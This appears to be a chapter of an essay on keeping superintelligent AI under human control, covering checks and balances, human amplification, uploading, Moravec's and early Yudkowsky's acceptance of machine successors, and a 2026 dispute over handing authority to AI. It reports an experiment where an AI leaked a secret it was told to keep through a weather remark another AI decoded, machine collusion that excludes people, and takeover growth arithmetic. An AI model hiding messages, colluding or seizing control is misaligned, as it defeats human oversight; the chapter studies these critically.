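Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* takes the United States Constitution as its model. The founders gave each official only the power needed for the job and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government in order to avoid tyranny. The chapter also describes how this could fail with machines. In one experiment, an AI was given secret bad news about Microsoft and ordered not to reveal it. Its investment advice included a remark about clouds on the horizon, which a person would take as small talk about the weather, but a second AI worked out the secret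 and changed its investment decision. Officials in Madison's system had less opportunity to conspire because they couldn't see inside one another's heads, whereas machines might read one another's source code and prove that they will keep their promises. Since people can't do that, the machines could make reliable bargains that leave people out.

The chapter also concedes that the balance may break if one participant grows almost as large as the rest of the world combined. Suppose one machine starts with 1% of the world's total capability, and everyone else's capability doubles each year. If the machine doubles its own every four months, it will match the rest of the world combined in a little over three years. If it doubles every week, it will do so in about seven weeks, less time than most courts need to hear a case.

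## Whether being surpassed would be a loss: merging with machines and yielding to them

Even if no court could restrain a superintelligence, it would not follow that people should regret building one. The six premises imply only that people would no longer decide what happens to them. Many early transhumanists accepted something close to that without much alarm. Some hoped to become superintelligent themselves, and some were willing to leave the future to machines, as parents leave it to their children. Others expected to be at the machines' mercy and looked for reasons the machines might be kind.

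### Amplified people

In his 1993 paper, Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for reaching superhuman ability by improving people with machines instead of building separate machine minds. He thought it had already begun, since anything that helps people find and share information makes them more intelligent in effect. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be easier than AI because the human brain already works and engineers would only have to add to it.

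Some of Vinge's projects could start at once. Chess tournaments might admit teams of one person and one computer, and software might link a small group so closely that it worked like a single organism. More ambitiously, surgeons might connect computers to the brain. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. To add a new channel without using up an existing one, surgeons might have to implant electrodes while the brain was still growing, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

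The chess project, which paired human players with computers, had the clearest result. Garry Kasparov played such a match in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. But the programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little to the best programs.

The same could happen in other fields. Suppose a person and a machine contribute equally to a partnership, and the machine's contribution doubles every two years while the person's stays the same. After twenty years the person supplies about a thousandth of the total. The person might still be in charge, as the owner of a large company can be, but only if the machine keeps following orders. Amplification therefore postpones the problem of control unless the human part improves too.

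Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change, but by the end of his paper he had given up that hope. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" whose brains had evolved to treat competition as deadly. A machine might lack that tendency. He still argued only that people should consider his proposals, because they might provide more options.

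Vinge was more hopeful in his 2005 talk. He thought that bans on research were futile, but that amplification might help researchers keep up as a runaway approached. Amplification might not slow events down, but in Wiener's terms it would shorten the time people need to understand them. Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge accepted the objection and suggested two remedies. Because nobody could ban secret military work, he wanted governments to encourage public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it. These remedies address the problem of an elite better than the problem of inherited violence, since a million amplified people could still fight a war.

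Max More expected the benefits of superintelligence to spread. In 1998 he thought it would most probably come from closer integration of people and machines, and could then quickly become common. A single superintelligence would make little difference beside billions of augmented people working in companies linked by software. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. On this view, there is no separate group of machines for people to lose control to.

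More's picture requires people to improve about as fast as machines do, and so far they have not. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are separate from their users, who mostly type or talk to them. Elon Musk still backs technology to amplify the brain, but Mills (2026) writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Musk also expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors".

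### Uploading as a route to safety

An upload would run entirely on a computer, with no slow human part. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that transfers a patient's mind one layer of brain at a time while the patient stays awake. The surgeon scans a layer, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient switch between the program and the living tissue. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process with the next layer until the skull is empty. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* also describes the possibility of sending a software copy of a person's consciousness at the speed of light to a mechanical body on another planet.

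Uploading is attractive for safety because an upload already has human values, including ones that nobody can put into words. The programmers in Yudkowsky's example had to teach their machine that people want more than permanent smiles, but an uploaded nurse would already know this. Her colleagues would also have known her for years, which would give them better evidence about her character than any test could give about a new machine's.

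However, nobody has known her when she could think a million times faster than everyone else or make a million copies of herself. The copies would share her faults, much as Drexler's spare cables might share a flaw in the steel. Vinge argued that a mind must grow to live forever, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He wondered what fellow feeling the larger mind could have for the person it had once been. At a million times human speed, a few thousand years of thought would take only a day or two, so she might soon stop being the person people knew.

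Uploading would therefore be safest if many people did it at about the same time and ran at moderate speeds. That would require the kind of agreement that competition makes difficult.

### Moravec's children

Moravec did not think people needed to stay in charge, with or without uploading. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the best robots of the time with simple invertebrates. He thought computers would become a thousand times more powerful in a decade, bringing robots to the level of reptiles. The abstract ends with machines outgrowing people, at which point humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

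In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He called them "children of our minds" because they would grow out of human work, learn human skills and share human goals. In a 1995 interview (online at Elon University), he said robots would no more mean human extinction than new children mean the extinction of their parents. He added that robots were much more likely than biological children to bring people back from the dead.

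The Futurist (1999) describes a long and idyllic retirement in the meantime, with people living on the wealth that robots produce, although they might end up with the status of pets or of animals in a nature reserve. In a version Vinge mentioned in 1998, unmodified people keep the Earth while competition is fierce everywhere else.

Critics found Moravec's cheerfulness alarming. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. That is unfair to Moravec, who did not want anyone killed, but his analogy between machines and children does leave out a lot. Parents usually live alongside their children for decades, and most children grow up caring about them. A company could build a robot that shares none of its makers' goals, and Bostrom's machine that turns the universe into park benches would not be anyone's heir in a meaningful sense.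 A few companies would also be choosing successors for everyone, while families decide for themselves whether to have children.

Moravec knew that the outcome was not automatic. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it," he said in another passage of the same interview, also reproduced by Elon University. He thought that designing the machines, and the corporate laws to control them, would be the most important thing humanity ever did. In one failure he described, a bankrupt company abandons its robotic research division in space, where nobody supervises it. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and start turning all the local materials into machines, which is a serious problem for the pensioners on Earth.

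Moravec's calm about losing control depended on people keeping it long enough to shape their successors. If the laws fail before then, people will have passed nothing on.

### Yudkowsky's allegiance

In 1998, Yudkowsky went further than Moravec. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He wrote that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them," though he did not know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms.

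Like his interim goal system, his argument relied on the idea that a more intelligent mind is more likely to find out what is truly good. Such a mind would then act on what it found far more effectively than people could, so he concluded that people should create it even at the risk of their own lives.

He concluded that even if superintelligences exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree if someone made them equally intelligent. No event could then prove him wrong, because he could treat kindness from the machines as confirmation and presume that they had a good reason for any killing.

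The argument relies on two separate premises. One is that morality is a matter of truth, like arithmetic, rather than an expression of what a particular kind of creature wants. If morality is such an expression, a superintelligence with very different wants makes no mistake when it acts on them. Philosophers have argued about this premise for centuries without settling it.

The other premise is that knowing the moral truth moves any mind to act on it. A burglar may sincerely agree that theft is wrong and still steal. Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. But this may be true only of people, and Bostrom pointed out in the same discussion that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Someone who gives each premise an even chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the plan only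 a one in four chance of working.

Even if both premises are true, the argument gives no reason to hurry, because the moral truth would still be there in fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted haste because a war fought with nanotechnology might destroy humanity first. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target rather than a prediction.

Yudkowsky later rejected the argument and became one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the danger, which argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. He and his co-authors expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like current methods. He and Nate Soares also published a book with the same message. A year later, in September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky,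 So8res and Sabien, 2026) still called for "all hands on deck".

A few people now hold a view close to his old one. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better replaced humanity. She quotes one essay that calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Teslo does not think this view is common, and she distinguishes it from the more popular hope that people will survive under a benevolent machine's rule.

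### Good's rule for dealing with superiors

People who expect to live under superior machines have reason to care how superiors treat inferiors. Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge remembered from the 1960s as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge could not find the source and asked readers for help in his list of references.

He thought the rule was wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe in it, and he admitted that it was hard to explain what anyone would gain by following it. He left it out of the version of his paper for the *Whole Earth Review*. People often benefit from following the ordinary golden rule because they meet again and can return favours. They might be no more able to return favours to a superintelligence than rabbits are to return them to people.

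A machine might still gain from kindness if it expected to meet something stronger than itself. Suppose that kindness costs it c, and there is a probability p that a stronger mind will one day treat it as it treated people, which would be worth B. Kindness then pays when

pB > c

Suppose looking after people takes 1% of a machine's resources, and a stronger mind would take everything from the machine if it didn't look after them. The machine should then be kind as long as p, the probability of meeting such a mind, is above 1%. That is plausible in an intelligence explosion, because each machine can expect its successor to surpass it.

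A machine that is certain nothing will ever surpass it, however, gains nothing by being kind. Its predecessor, if it can foresee this, has no reason to expect kindness in return, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier machine, including those that deal with people. The rule therefore protects people only if no machine is ever sure that it is the last, or if some machines are kind without expecting to gain by it.

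Vinge also thought that if people managed to follow the rule, that would be some evidence that such kindness is possible. The evidence so far is mixed. People make sacrifices to protect many animals, but they also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Vinge was thinking of how people treat animals when he wrote that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He suggested that superior minds might keep human-like ones as components, for jobs as dull as processing signals. These human-like minds might have a single-minded dedication that would have put a person of his own time "in a mental hospital".

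In a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies two years later, Vinge looked for gentler models of competition. Bacteria consume one another, but they also exchange genes so freely that losers often contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its staff and much of its knowledge usually go elsewhere. Vinge imagined superhuman minds that join to work on a hard problem and then split into smaller minds, with the losers still taking part.

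This would be much less cruel than the way people treat rabbits, but it would mainly preserve knowledge. Superhuman minds might keep everything that people knew and have no further use for the people, just as a company that buys a rival may keep the patents and close the factory. That would still be a very large loss for the people.

### Hope, destiny and religion

Several participants in the 1998 discussion noticed how much these hopes resembled religion. Brin placed them in a long tradition of trying to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour and mental discipline, to which "techno-transcendentalism" added knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. He wrote that such movements often despised ordinary society and offered salvation outside it.

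Max More also saw Christian hopes for the end of the world in the idea of the Singularity. Yudkowsky did little to hide the resemblance, since one of his names for it was the "Techno-Rapture".

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be right, so the resemblance does not refute anyone. Brin himself thought a singularity was very likely, partly because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast, he argued, that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. That danger is a good reason to want such growth, but it does little to show that the growth will happen.

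Vinge told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs", and that any thinker who denied having a bias was deceiving himself. He was therefore suspicious when Yudkowsky combined "good" with "inevitable", although he added that the combination is sometimes true and that people had to watch how events unfolded.

The claims that the Singularity is good and that it is inevitable are dangerous together because each makes the other harder to question. Someone who doubts that the Singularity is good hears that nobody can stop it, and someone who thinks people could stop it hears that they would be foolish to try. Vinge had made the claim of inevitability himself when he wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will.

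Sandberg had a more practical complaint, that treating the Singularity as destiny made people feel helpless. This matters for control because people who believe nothing can be done do not build safeguards or negotiate treaties, and if enough of them stop trying, the prediction comes true partly because they believed it.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the consensus. In November he published the lecture as an essay,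 *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and stressed that the views were his own.

On 25 November, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. He had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

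Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

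Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if another arrangement were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

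Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches everything else Amodei has said in public.

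### Control given away

Amodei's distinction is useful, but the size of the job matters less than whether people can take it back. A passenger in a self-driving car has given up the task of driving but keeps control as long as the car stops when told to. A country that lets a machine run its hospitals also keeps control if it still has doctors who could take over. After twenty years without such doctors, it would have lost control of the hospitals, even if the machine had never disobeyed and voters had approved every step.

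Letting people overrule a machine can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a machine makes the wrong decision for 1 patient in 100, and a person for 5 in 100. If people replace one in ten of the machine's decisions with their own, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, or 4,000 extra mistakes among a million patients. This is a serious argument for handing decisions over to machines. But the calculation assumes that the machine makes only isolated mistakes. If it might one day pursue the wrong aim in every case at once, the ability to overrule it could matter far more than avoiding those extra mistakes.

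A permanent handover gives up that ability. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided that people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right values. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that. Good's proviso raises the same difficulty, but the stakes are higher here because people could not correct the mistake afterwards. They would also need to settle who may give control away. An adult can sign over their own savings, but a laboratory cannot consent for everyone else, and one generation could hardly consent for all later ones.

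People must also be free to refuse, but some of those closest to the technology do not think they are. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that permanent rule by a machine was "not my preferred outcome", but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other way for things to go. Mowshowitz also dislikes the prospect, and the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. If the employee is right that it can no longer be stopped, people would be surrendering control because they expected to lose it anyway.
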